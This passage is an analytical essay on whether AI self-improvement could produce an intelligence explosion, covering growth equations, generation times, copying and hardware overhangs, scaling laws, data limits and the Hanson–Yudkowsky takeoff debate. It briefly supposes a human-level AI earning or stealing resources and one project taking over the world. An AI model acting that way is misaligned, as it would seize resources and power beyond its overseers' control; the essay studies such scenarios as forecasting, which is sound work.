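- λ measures how much extra progress comes from adding researchers at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many people make progress twice as fast. It is usually lower, because people duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate.
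- β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as technology advances. If β is 0, each further percentage gain is as easy as the last. The higher β is, the faster the difficulty rises.

With a constant number of researchers, this equation gives growth slower than exponential. If β is 0.5, for example, technology grows roughly with the square of time. Jones attributed the steady growth of modern economies to the growing number of researchers.

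AI could itself supply the growing workforce. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research a given amount of computing can do, and let C be the stock of computing. Then the workforce is L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β). If C stays fixed, δC^λ is a constant k, and the equation becomes dA/dt = kA^p, where p = 1 + λ − β is the growth exponent. Growth is exponential when p is 1 and slower than exponential when p is below 1. When p is above 1, growth is hyperbolic and A reaches infinity at a finite date.

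With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, p is 1.3. When A doubles, the same computers do the work of twice as many researchers, which multiplies research output by 2^0.8, or 1.74. Further gains also become harder by a factor of 2^0.5, or 1.41. The percentage growth rate therefore rises by 23% (1.74/1.41 ≈ 1.23), so each doubling takes 81% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes two years, the next three take about 1.6, 1.3 and 1.1 years, and the infinite series adds up to about 10.7 years. If the values of λ and β are swapped, p is 0.7 and each doubling takes 23% longer than the last.

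Much of the literature uses a different number for the same threshold. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) defines the returns to research, r, as the growth rate of outputs divided by the growth rate of inputs. In Jones's equation, the percentage growth rate of A is δ L^λ A^(−β). For that rate to stay steady while L grows, A^β has to grow as fast as L^λ, so A has to grow λ/β times as fast as L. Therefore r = λ/β, which exceeds 1 when λ is larger than β. This is also when p exceeds 1.

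Ord uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, while Davidson and his co-authors use it for the ratio λ/β. In the worked example the exponent is 1.3 and the ratio is 1.6, so two papers could print different values of r while making the same assumption. The ratio also doesn't determine how soon the formula reaches infinity, even when the first doubling time is fixed. The ratio is 2 both when λ = 1 and β = 0.5 and when λ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, but if the first doubling takes two years, the formula reaches infinity after about 7 years in the first case and about 30 in the second.

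Falling below the threshold doesn't make progress slow. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, work through a case where fully automated research doubles the power of AI software in its first month, with no more computing and no losses from duplicated work. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, yet software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. If r is 3, the second doubling takes 19 days and the third 12, and the formula reaches infinity in under three months. Eth and Davidson judge the first year at r = 0.7 to be roughly comparable to today's yearly improvement in the most advanced systems, which also comes from better hardware and higher spending. (Estimates of the real r for AI software fall on both sides of 1, and *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* stresses how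 wide the uncertainty is.)

The step L = CA deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because it treats a better AI as a larger number of equally good researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, on this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper proposes tracking the share of research tasks that AI can do at all separately from how much it produces per unit of computing on those tasks. A gain in efficiency adds workers for the tasks AI can already do, but it doesn't by itself let AI do a task that no number of copies can manage. Ord makes a similar point when he calls the standard model a "labour explosion". He thinks it may still be a useful lower bound, since an AI could also spend its effort on becoming more intelligent.

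### The condition for infinity

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, every growth path faster than exponential reaches infinity. Ord shows that this follows from the choice of a power of A and doesn't hold for other equations. He starts from the general form dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function that stays positive. Climbing from one level to a slightly higher one takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these small times from the starting level to infinity gives the date of the singularity:

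t* = ∫ dA/f(A)

If the sum is finite, the curve reaches infinity at that date; otherwise, it never reaches infinity. Ord calls the finite case the blow-up condition.

For f(A) = A^2, starting from 1, the sum is exactly 1, as in the table. It grows without limit for f(A) = A, so exponential growth never reaches infinity, and also for f(A) = A log A, which is close to Kurzweil's equation. Moravec had found the range between V = W and V = W^2 hard to analyse, and the blow-up condition shows where in that range the boundary lies. Growth stays finite at every finite time for functions that grow like A log A, and also for A log A log(log A), which gives a triple exponential. Raising the last factor to any power above 1 produces an infinity.

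Kurzweil's form of growth therefore falls in a narrow range between exponential and hyperbolic growth. Ord thinks it could arise if each of A researchers benefits slightly from the work of all the others, in proportion to log A. He adds that almost any loss from duplicated work or scarcer ideas would push growth out of this range.

Whether a growth curve reaches infinity is a poor guide to its speed. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), Moravec solved the equation for exponents just above 1. With an exponent of 1.01 and a start of 1, the quantity becomes infinite at t = 100. But it doesn't pass a million until t = 12.9, only a little sooner than an ordinary exponential, which takes until 13.8. Kurzweil's curve never becomes infinite, but it passes a million at t = 2.7 and stays ahead of Moravec's until the last instant before t = 100. To predict whether AI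 will become a million times more capable within a few years, you need the starting rate and the size of p, not just whether p is above the threshold.

### How long one pass around the loop takes

All these equations assume that each tiny improvement starts helping with the next one immediately. Real improvements arrive in rounds. An AI system helps design its successor, which engineers must train and test before it can contribute to the next design. Ord calls the length of each round the generation time, and his main result is that whether growth becomes infinite in a finite time depends much more on the generation time than on the size of the gains.

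In a model by Ray Solomonoff, the rounds get shorter. Ord's simplified version assumes that computing speed first doubles in two years and that AI does all the research needed to keep it doubling. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the one after that three months. The series 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... adds up to 4, so in this model the speed becomes infinite after four years. In Jones's terms, λ is 1 and β is 0, which is why the total is so much shorter than the 10.7 years in the earlier example.

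*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff 1985) describes the original model, which also includes spending. In the model, the cost of computing halves every four years when only human computer scientists work on it, and faster as people buy artificial ones. If a year's spending could buy, at the starting price, machines equal to the whole human community of computer scientists, the equations reach infinity in 4.6 years. With a tenth of that spending they take about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.5. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that point, but he thought it very likely that, with a tenth of the spending, the research community would grow at least a hundredfold within the 11 years. In an afterthought he suggested that a large machine would gain more than proportionally from extra capacity because its parts could communicate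 much better than separate scientists do, which would put λ above 1.

A system that improves in rounds of fixed length cannot reach infinity in a finite time. Suppose it starts at 2 and in each round adds the square of its current level. Its levels are 2, 6, 42, 1,806, then about 3.3 million and 10.7 trillion. Growth is very fast, but the level is still finite after any finite number of rounds. The smooth equation dA/dt = A^2, also starting from 2, reaches infinity halfway through the first round, while the system that works in rounds is still at 2. It does so only because it assumes that gains feed back at once.

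Under Ord's theorem, capability that grows in rounds reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite total and capability rises without limit. If the nth round takes 1/n years, the total has no limit, so capability can't reach infinity at a finite date, however large the gains are. If the nth round takes 1/n^2 years, infinitely many rounds fit into about 1.6 years, and adding just 1 to capability each round would be enough. Moravec had reached much the same threshold by asking how fast each generation of computers has to be. The generations' arrival dates converge if the nth generation is n^2 times as fast as the first, but not if it is only n times as fast.

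The theorem is correct, but it can mislead about which process would be more dramatic. Ord compares two extreme cases. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A, and A never becomes infinite in finite time. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n, and A becomes infinite after about 101 years. If both start at 1, then after four rounds and roughly two years A is a number 620 digits long in the first case and about 3 in the second, so the first process is the more explosive one for any question about the next few decades.

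Generation time matters more in practice because it limits how soon a gain can be used for anything else. Forecasters usually report doubling times, which depend on both the length of a round and the size of its gain. In the sequence 2, 6, 42, 1,806, the doubling time falls towards zero even though every round takes the same time. So a shrinking doubling time is evidence of growth faster than exponential, but it can't show that the rounds are getting shorter.

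### What happens when the rounds stop getting shorter

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. The loops that could improve AI take very different amounts of time. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades, while designing a better training run takes months. An AI can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but the gains would probably run out early if the model itself stayed the same.

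Eth and Davidson name the months needed to train each new system as one of two major obstacles to a software-driven explosion, along with the fixed supply of computing for experiments. They think researchers could overcome the training delay because better algorithms have also made training more efficient, and each training run could be shorter than the last. Ord accepts that rounds may become much shorter but expects them to reach a minimum length.

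Experiments could set that minimum too. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), Hendrik Luuk simulated agents that make discoveries by choosing hypotheses and testing them. More intelligent agents chose better hypotheses, but each test took the same time for every agent. When tests were slow and most hypotheses were useless, an agent that knew the best choice 90% of the time finished 8.9 times sooner than one that knew it 10% of the time. Even an agent that always knew the best choice needed 902 units of time with slow tests, compared with 9.4 when tests ran a hundred times faster. The simulation builds in its main conclusion, because no agent can invent a quicker test or learn more from each one, but it does show that an agent can be many times faster than its rivals and still take a long time.

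A numerical example shows the effect of a minimum generation time. Suppose that each generation of AI doubles capability, that the first takes 12 months, and that each later one takes 10% less time than the last. With no minimum, capability becomes infinite after exactly ten years. If no generation can take less than a month, generations reach that limit after 24 doublings and a little over nine years, when capability has grown about 17 million times. Capability then doubles every month, twelve times as often as at the start, but the growth rate no longer rises. At ten years, capability is about 8.6 billion times its starting level.

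Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go through roughly these phases. Progress is exponential at first, at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall and the growth rate climbs, so growth is faster than exponential. Once research is fully automated and generation times can't fall any further, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches some ceiling. The period that looks like a jump is therefore a transition between two exponentials. How abrupt it looks depends on how quickly AI takes over the work and how far generation times fall.

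The ceiling need not be near the limits of intelligence itself. Ord lists several lower ceilings that an explosion could hit first, including the limits of silicon chips, the limits of neural networks with a given amount of computing, and gaps in the training data. An explosion might also stall because of some weakness in the AI that started it. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill likewise treat acceleration as one part of an S-curve, since r has to fall below 1 as a technology nears its physical limits.

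Human population has already gone through such a change. Davidson and his co-authors use it as an example of growth with r above 1. The population was about 200 million in the year 0, and its successive doublings took 1,100, 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to the historical figures and found that it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Their formula did well for decades and was only about a tenth too high in 2000, but by 2010 it was more than half too high. In October 2026 it gives over a trillion people, when the true figure is a little over eight billion. It failed because couples chose to have fewer children, which the formula had no term for. A hyperbola fitted to AI progress could likewise be accurate for years and still be wrong about where the progress leads.

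### Chalmers's premise and Thorstad's reply

Philosophers have stated the argument behind the equations in words. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), David Chalmers gave Good's argument a more careful form. He argued that after enough rounds of redesign, the result is as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. He noted that the argument depends on a proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

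He also described how the thesis could fail. A 10% gain in intelligence might lead to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Compounded, these gains would never total more than about 21%. In Ord's terms, capability no longer rises without limit, so even instantaneous generations would not produce an explosion. If the thesis holds exactly and each generation is 10% better than the last, capability grows exponentially with the number of generations, increasing a millionfold after about 145. Whether that takes a week or several centuries depends on the time per generation, which the thesis does not specify.

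Chalmers thought the gains were more likely to grow than to shrink. He pointed to Alan Turing, who helped create the computer even though his design abilities were fairly close to an average person's, relative to the whole range of possible minds. David Thorstad objects in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that such examples come from a small range of intelligence at an early stage of a technology. They can't show that proportionate gains would continue through many rounds of self-improvement, which the argument requires.

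Thorstad also expects diminishing returns, partly because ideas get harder to find. He cites Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that by 2014, keeping Moore's law going took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This supports his conclusion less than it appears to, because eighteen times as many researchers is about four doublings of effort, and chip density doubled about twenty times over the same period. That makes r about 5, far above the threshold. Davidson and colleagues give a similar figure for chips when they count all the inputs to research. Rising difficulty slows self-improvement to a halt only if it outpaces the growth in research ability. The chip figure doesn't establish r for AI software, which may be much lower, and it measures density rather than intelligence.

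Thorstad's other main argument is stronger. He points out that exponential growth in computing has often brought only roughly linear gains in performance. Kurzweil had used much the same observation against Moravec's infinity. It doesn't remove an infinity by itself, because if a quantity grows without limit by some date, so does its logarithm. But it makes a large difference to any explosion that stops at a finite level. A millionfold gain in efficiency is about twenty doublings, so if each doubling adds the same amount of ability, the whole explosion adds twenty times that amount. That might take a system from the level of a good researcher to far beyond any human, or it might produce a somewhat better researcher that costs very little to run.

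### What the equations leave open

A measurement of p or r describes only the range it covers. The blow-up condition depends on the whole path from the present level upwards, so slow growth now can come before an explosion, and fast growth can die out. Suppose that p is 0.7 until capability has grown a thousandfold and 1.3 after that, and that growth starts at 100% a year. For the first 23 years the growth rate falls steadily, to about 13%, and anyone who measured it would conclude that self-improvement was petering out. About 26 years after that, the formula reaches infinity. Ord accepts that a measured exponent above 1 is some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 some evidence against it, but he thinks the evidence is limited.

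Rising growth rates are not enough to make capability infinite in finite time either. Suppose capability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and keeps to that pattern. This is faster than any exponential, but Ord notes that it amounts to growth like e^(0.05t^2), which never reaches infinity and is slower than Kurzweil's double exponential. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines an intelligence explosion as capability going to infinity in finite time, so the path that reached 8.6 billion times its starting level in ten years would not count as one. The paper uses "self-sustaining acceleration" for AI that can speed up its own progress without more people or computing from outside.

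The equations are also silent on what A should stand for. For some measures an infinity would be unremarkable. If A is the average time a system works before making a mistake, it becomes infinite on the day the system stops making mistakes, and the percentage of correct answers simply reaches 100. Ord warns that the task-length measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, behaves somewhat like this. METR estimates how long a task, in human working time, an AI can complete with a given reliability. An infinite score would mean perfect reliability on tasks of the kind METR tests, and the system could still be poor at learning on the job or at original work. (Changing the scale on which one plots a measure can also turn a straight line into an exponential.)

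Most models that produce precise dates use software efficiency for A because there is no agreed unit of intelligence. Yudkowsky complained in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that nobody had formally modelled smarter agents producing still smarter ones, and Ord finds that the gap remains in 2026. Generation time is easier to measure, and Ord suggests that governments could require the leading laboratories to report how long each round of training takes. These reports could show whether the rounds were steadily getting shorter, which benchmark scores can't. But Ord doesn't think safety depends on whether the rounds can shrink to zero. Even a tenfold speedup in research from AI, with the curve otherwise unchanged, would bring a decade of progress each year.

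## Whether copying, reading and pooling information could produce a jump

The growth equations describe machines that help design their successors. A machine might also gain a great deal without being redesigned, by copying itself, reading what people have written, or moving onto computers that had been doing something else. In each case it would draw on an overhang, a stock of unused computing power or recorded knowledge that built up before the machine existed, and it might use up that stock very quickly. *AI Takeoff* lists large overhangs among Yudkowsky's reasons for thinking a hard takeoff is more likely than a soft one.

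### Copying, pooling and speed

Kurzweil says machine intelligence will soar past ours partly because machines can share their knowledge instantly. Copying is about that fast. A trained neural network is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and copying the list copies the network's skills. The largest version of Llama 3.1, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, which fill about 810 gigabytes. A connection of 100 gigabits a second, common inside data centres, moves that much in just over a minute. Each new surgeon, by contrast, has to train for more than a decade.

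Copying a system gives more systems the same skill, but it doesn't let any one copy solve harder problems. More copies can, however, make more attempts. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown and colleagues (2024) had an open model try to repair real software faults. It repaired 15.9% of them with one attempt per fault and 56% with 250 attempts per fault, using automatic tests to identify the correct repairs. On mathematics problems without such tests, the usual ways of choosing among the answers stopped improving after a few hundred attempts, although the model kept producing correct answers. Running many copies is therefore much more useful when correct answers are easy to recognise.

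Pooling what copies learn is harder than copying them. If a thousand copies work on a thousand jobs and each learns something different, nobody can simply add their new weights together. Averaging the weights sometimes works, and commenters on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a LessWrong post that scores an old debate about hard takeoff, cite successes with both image and language models. One of them notes that the networks must share a starting point and early training, which rules out most pairs of models from different companies. The dependable method is to collect the copies' records and train a new version on all of them. What each copy learned then reaches the others only with the next version, so pooling takes at least as long as training that version.

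The case would be different for a system that learned continuously on the job and could easily merge what its copies learned. A million copies would together gain over 2,700 years of working experience every day. So far, companies have mostly trained skills into models before deploying them. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) describes a supply chain of firms that build practice environments, where models learn to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. The essay argues that this preparation would be pointless if models were about to start learning for themselves at work.

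The case for speed starts with how slow neurons are. Kurzweil estimates that the connections between them perform about 200 operations a second, at least a million times slower than electronics. Yudkowsky made a similar comparison in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He wrote that a single two-gigahertz processor core performs about 10^15 operations in sequence in a week, a period that sounds short to a person. A mind that ran a million times faster than ours would live through a year in 32 seconds.

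Language models come nowhere near a million times human speed. They write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each new token the computer has to fetch all the model's weights from memory. Meta ran the full-precision Llama 3.1 on sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together can read about 54 terabytes a second. At that rate, fetching the 810 gigabytes of weights takes 15 milliseconds, so one copy can write at most about 66 tokens a second, some twenty times as fast as a person talks. In late 2024, the chip maker Cerebras reported 969 tokens a second for the same model on special hardware, or about 300 times talking speed. A capable mind running that fast would have an enormous advantage, since it could do a year's thinking in about thirty hours, but a millionfold speedup would be more than three thousand times faster still.

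One fetch of a model's weights from memory can serve hundreds of conversations at once, so current hardware runs many copies much more efficiently than one very fast copy. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky had suspected the reverse, that a midsize cluster of computers could think much faster than a human even with less total computing power. He also held that ten thousand researchers can't do in one year what a hundred could do in a hundred years, because later ideas depend on earlier ones. By that standard, the additional copies that current hardware mostly provides are less valuable than additional speed would be.

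### How many copies the training hardware could run

Training a language model takes far more computing than running it, so whoever has just trained one also has the hardware to run a great many copies. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text, and running the model takes about two. Meta reports that it trained Llama 3.1 on 15.6 trillion tokens, using 3.8 × 10^25 operations. A copy that writes ten tokens a second, three times talking speed, uses about 2.6 × 10^20 operations a year. The computation used in training could therefore run roughly 150,000 copies for a year.

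The size of the model cancels out of this calculation, because a larger model costs proportionally more both to train and to run. What increases the number of copies is the amount of training text. (Meta's 16,384 chips needed only a little over two months of full-speed work for the training, so at the same efficiency the cluster could run about 800,000 copies at any one time.)

Estimates for a future human-level system are much higher. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky (2022) calculated that the computing power used to create the first such system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. If training takes 10^30 operations and each copy uses 10^14 operations a second, the result is about 320 million copies. That training run would be about 26,000 times the size of Meta's.

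These figures count streams of text, which aren't equivalent to workers. Systems trained to reason often write tens of thousands of tokens before they answer. At ten tokens a second, an answer that takes 100,000 tokens keeps a copy busy for nearly three hours. The copies also have the same blind spots, and the company wants its chips for paying customers and for training the next model.

Whether the copies produce a jump depends mainly on how useful the previous model was, since it ran on the same chips in similar numbers. If the old model completed 40% of some kind of task and the new one completes 50%, the switch raises output by a quarter. If the old model completed none, all of the new model's output is added at once. Long jobs fall between these cases. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes a hundred-step job about once in 170 attempts. At 99% it finishes more than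 one in three, so a modest gain in reliability multiplies the number of finished jobs by about sixty. A company that went straight from the first system to the second would see something close to a jump. If it released versions at 97% and 98% on the way, they would finish about 5% and 13% of the jobs, and customers would have some warning.

The amount of spare hardware also depends on whether the hardware or the software comes first. If computers improve for decades before anyone works out how to write the program, it can immediately run in vast numbers or at great speed. If the program arrives as soon as computers can barely run it, there is no spare hardware. In the debate, Yudkowsky imagined emulated human minds that start at ten thousand times human speed. Within an hour, roughly a year for them, they might upgrade themselves to a hundred thousand times human speed, and an hour after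 that to a million. But he conceded that if the first emulations came early and ran at a hundredth of human speed, they would give their owners no special advantage.

AI has so far followed the second course. Companies have trained each generation of models with about as much computing power as they could buy, and new abilities have often appeared first in systems that were expensive to run. Copies then become cheap to run. Cottier and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Epoch AI, found that the price of matching a given test score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test. A new ability can so go from scarce to abundant within a year or two, which is very fast but still gives people a chance to see what is coming.

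### A fast reader let loose in the library

Bostrom suggested in *Superintelligence* that knowledge might cause the jump. A machine that understood text as well as a person but read far faster could absorb the contents of the world's libraries in a short time. On this view, its understanding would stay at human level only briefly, because it would have so much left to read.

A reading group on LessWrong discussed the idea in *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*. One commenter asked why a machine that could read so fast would not have read most of the internet earlier, when it was less intelligent and still learning to read. The same objection applied to spare hardware, since a project would normally use any easy source of improvement before it reached human level. Another participant answered that machines below some threshold might be unable to use text at all, but added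 that the jump at that threshold would still need an explanation. The same participant suggested that a human-level system could earn or steal resources that its makers never had. These might transform a project run by a few people in a basement, but would matter much less to a well-funded government programme.

The commenter who expected machines to read first was right. Language models learned to understand text by reading it, so no machine reached human-level understanding before it had read a vast amount. OpenAI's GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens in 2020, and Llama 3.1 trained on about fifty times as many four years later. A person who read for eight hours a day for seventy years would get through about four billion tokens, so Llama 3.1 read nearly four thousand times as much.

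The reading produced very broad knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, from law to medicine, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. No person knows as much across so many fields, yet GPT-4 still made reasoning mistakes that a careful schoolchild would avoid. This fits rather well with another reading group member's argument that fast reading gives only theoretical knowledge, and that people learn the most from practice and setbacks.

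One objection from the discussion has held up better than the rest of Bostrom's case. If a machine already has superhuman memory and reading speed and is held back only by its reasoning, it will be superhuman overall as soon as its reasoning reaches human level. This is true, and language models do have this uneven mix of abilities. Any machine will therefore be "human-level" only briefly, if at all. But its reasoning could still take years to reach human level, with each version more useful than the last.

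### What each improvement in prediction costs

A language model trains by predicting the next token. Its error, called the loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that it gave to the token that really came next. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and found that a simple formula fitted their losses:

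L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited text, since nobody can predict every word. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from finite text. Such formulas are called scaling laws. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. The table applies their estimates to the third term.

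| Training text (tokens) | Extra loss from finite text |
| --- | --- |
| 100 billion | 0.342 |
| 1 trillion | 0.179 |
| 10 trillion | 0.094 |
| 100 trillion | 0.049 |

Each tenfold increase in text removes a little under half of the remaining extra loss, so halving it takes about 12 times as much text. Halving the second term takes a model nearly 8 times as large. Since the computing needed grows with N times D, halving both takes about 90 times as much computing. The next halving takes another 90-fold increase and lowers the loss by only half as much. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) refitted the published data and found β closer to 0.37, which lowers the factor of 90 to about 50 but still gives diminishing returns.

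Progress looked steady in calendar time because companies increased their spending exponentially. Llama 3.1 used about 120 times as much computing as GPT-3. If spending had stayed level, prediction would have improved much more slowly, through better chips and methods alone.

The law describes prediction loss, not a limit on ability. A model gets most of its early gains from easy regularities such as grammar and common phrases. The small loss that remains includes the tokens that take real understanding to predict, like the number at the end of a long calculation. Scores on single tests sometimes rise abruptly while the loss falls smoothly. So the scaling laws are evidence against a jump in prediction from more reading, but we can infer little from them about what people could do with slightly better predictions.

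### When the text runs out

Villalobos and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the usable stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate allows for discarding poor text and training on good text more than once. If trends at the time continued, they expected developers to train a model on all of it between 2026 and 2032, or sooner if developers trained smaller models on unusually large amounts of text.

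Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models in 2025 on 36 trillion tokens, including some text written by earlier models. That is about an eighth of the central estimate of the stock. Under the scaling law, reading the other seven-eighths would remove roughly half of the extra loss that comes from finite text. A model that read a twelfth of the stock would have gained nearly as much understanding as one that read an eighth, and the last of the text will add very little. Repetition stretches the supply somewhat. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found that a model learns almost as much from reading the same text up to four times as from the same amount of new text, but that further repetition soon stops helping.

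Developers can also have models write the training text, but errors can compound. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before. The rare parts of the original data disappeared, and eventually the output was nonsense. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) showed that this doesn't happen if the original human text stays in the training data. Synthetic text works well for rephrasing scarce material, producing worked exercises and teaching a small model what a large one knows. But a model that writes about chemistry adds no observations of chemicals. To get new information this way, developers need something outside the model to check what it writes.

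In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answers. In reinforcement learning on such tasks, a model attempts a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained R1-Zero this way in 2025 without showing it any human examples of reasoning, and its score on a difficult school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. Earlier, DeepMind had trained AlphaGo Zero to play Go without using any human games. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then beat the version that had defeated a world champion by 100 games to none. When the rules provide a perfect and instant check, a system needs only computing power to gain experience, and it can go far beyond the human record in days.

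Researchers disagree about how much of this is new ability. Yue and colleagues (2025) gave models hundreds of attempts at each problem before and after reinforcement learning. The models did better on a single attempt after the training, but with enough attempts the original models solved more of the problems, which suggests that the training had mostly made existing abilities reliable. Reinforcement learning is also inefficient. Ordinary training lets a model learn from every token, while a pass or a fail provides at most one bit of information after an attempt that may run to tens of thousands of tokens. Wiblin (2026) draws on several of Ord's essays about this inefficiency in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. In one of them, *How well does RL scale?*, Ord estimated that matching the gain from letting a model think 100 times as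 long takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

The sceptical forecast *A Bear Case* predicted that reinforcement learning would not generalise meaningfully beyond areas with easily verified answers. It expected models to beat FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems with checkable answers, by the end of 2025, but allowed that this might take years. Models solved under 2% of the problems when the set appeared in late 2024, and about 40% of those in its three easier tiers by December 2025. This fell short of the forecast but was still a huge advance, in the kind of subject where the sceptic expected reinforcement learning to work. It doesn't show whether the method works equally well for running a company or judging a legal strategy, where it may take years to find out whether an answer was correct.

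In other fields, checking an answer requires an experiment, and experiments can't be rushed. *AI Takeoff* gives dependence on real-world feedback as one reason self-improvement might take years or decades. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century. By 2022 DeepMind had published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. This was an overhang in the full sense, a stock of data that a new method turned into a vast number of results almost at once. Few sciences have an archive as large and uniform. Where nobody has collected the data, an AI would have to start by collecting it, which is slow.

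### Hanson, Yudkowsky and where ability comes from

Hanson and Yudkowsky's quarrel over hard takeoff reflected a disagreement about what makes a mind capable. Hanson distinguished a system's "architecture", its most important and least modular features, from its "content", the many small modules that it can gain one at a time. He thought that content mattered most. If many AI developers shared standards and bought content from each other, and their systems improved mainly by accumulating it, the whole industry might grow very quickly, but it is hard to see how one project could quickly get far ahead of the others.

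His example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in the 1960s. The team's stated aim was to use its tools to make better tools, but its progress never took off. Hanson concluded that useful tools require thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of makers and users. He also calculated that twenty deep insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would multiply it by about a million. He thought even this would be nowhere near enough for one project to take over the world, as Yudkowsky's scenario required. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* adds that progress, measured by how often other researchers cite each paper, isn't "lumpy" in any academic field, meaning that it doesn't come in a few large pieces.

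Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights into how to learn could matter more than any stock of content, because a good enough learner would produce its own. He also doubted that AI projects could trade what their systems had learned. He argued that two systems that each see an apple will form their own internal concepts of it, and neither can read the other's. Developers would therefore find it easier to let each new system learn everything again. His main evidence for the importance of architecture came from evolution. A chimpanzee's brain has a quarter of the volume of a human's, but four chimpanzees together can't do what one human can.

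The success of language models counts against both of them. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to think that feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture could produce human-level intelligence. He admired Cyc, a project whose staff wrote down common-sense facts by hand, and *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes his expectation that serious attempts at AI would import its knowledge. The leading language models were instead developed by training an architecture on raw text, and Cyc had no visible part in them. Hanson also thought that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, a view that very few people who follow the field would now defend.

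Yudkowsky was wrong about which method would work. He recalled that when asked whether he was using neural networks, he answered "I think emphatically not". He also compared attempts to get intelligence from sheer computing power, which later succeeded, to hitting the problem with a big rock. One commenter on the scoring post adds that Yudkowsky had thought consumer hardware from 2008 could hold a human-level mind that could learn, whereas consumer hardware in 2023 held only a subhuman one that no longer learned.

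Hanson was closer to right about content. He told Yudkowsky that an AI would need to inherit big chunks of humanity's accumulated knowledge, and language models do so more completely than he imagined. Without trillions of words from people, the same architecture would contain no knowledge. But Hanson also expected content to be modular and developers to trade it in pieces, and neither has happened. Companies retrain their large models on the whole collection and discard much of the old work, as one would expect from Yudkowsky's account.

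In his argument with Hanson about trade, Yudkowsky said that different AIs would hold their concepts in different private languages. This is true of the weights of unrelated models, but he overlooked that the models might share a public language such as English. In 2023 a Stanford team spent less than $600 fine-tuning a small Meta model on 52,000 exchanges generated by an OpenAI model. The result was a passable imitation of the OpenAI model's manner. Developers have used this method ever since, with or without the permission of the company whose model they imitate, which makes it hard to keep a lead. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and within about a year Google and Anthropic both had models of roughly the same standard. Hanson had predicted that leaks and shared standards would keep competitors close together. Yudkowsky's reply still stands, though, since AI companies that stay level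 with each other could all leave unaided humans behind.

The best test of the power of architecture is the transformer, the network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that nearly all large language models use. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that algorithms had improved so fast that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, and that the transformer was worth almost two years of this progress. That would make it one large contribution among many, as Hanson would expect. However, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) ran scaling experiments on transformers and the design they replaced, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing. At the largest scales, the change of design accounted for most of the efficiency gains that they could explain.

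If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a deep insight can be decisive without producing a jump. The first transformer, in 2017, trained for three and a half days on eight chips and improved modestly on earlier translation systems. GPT-3, three years later, used more than ten thousand times as much computing. People saw years of steady progress from one idea because the computing that revealed its value grew gradually.

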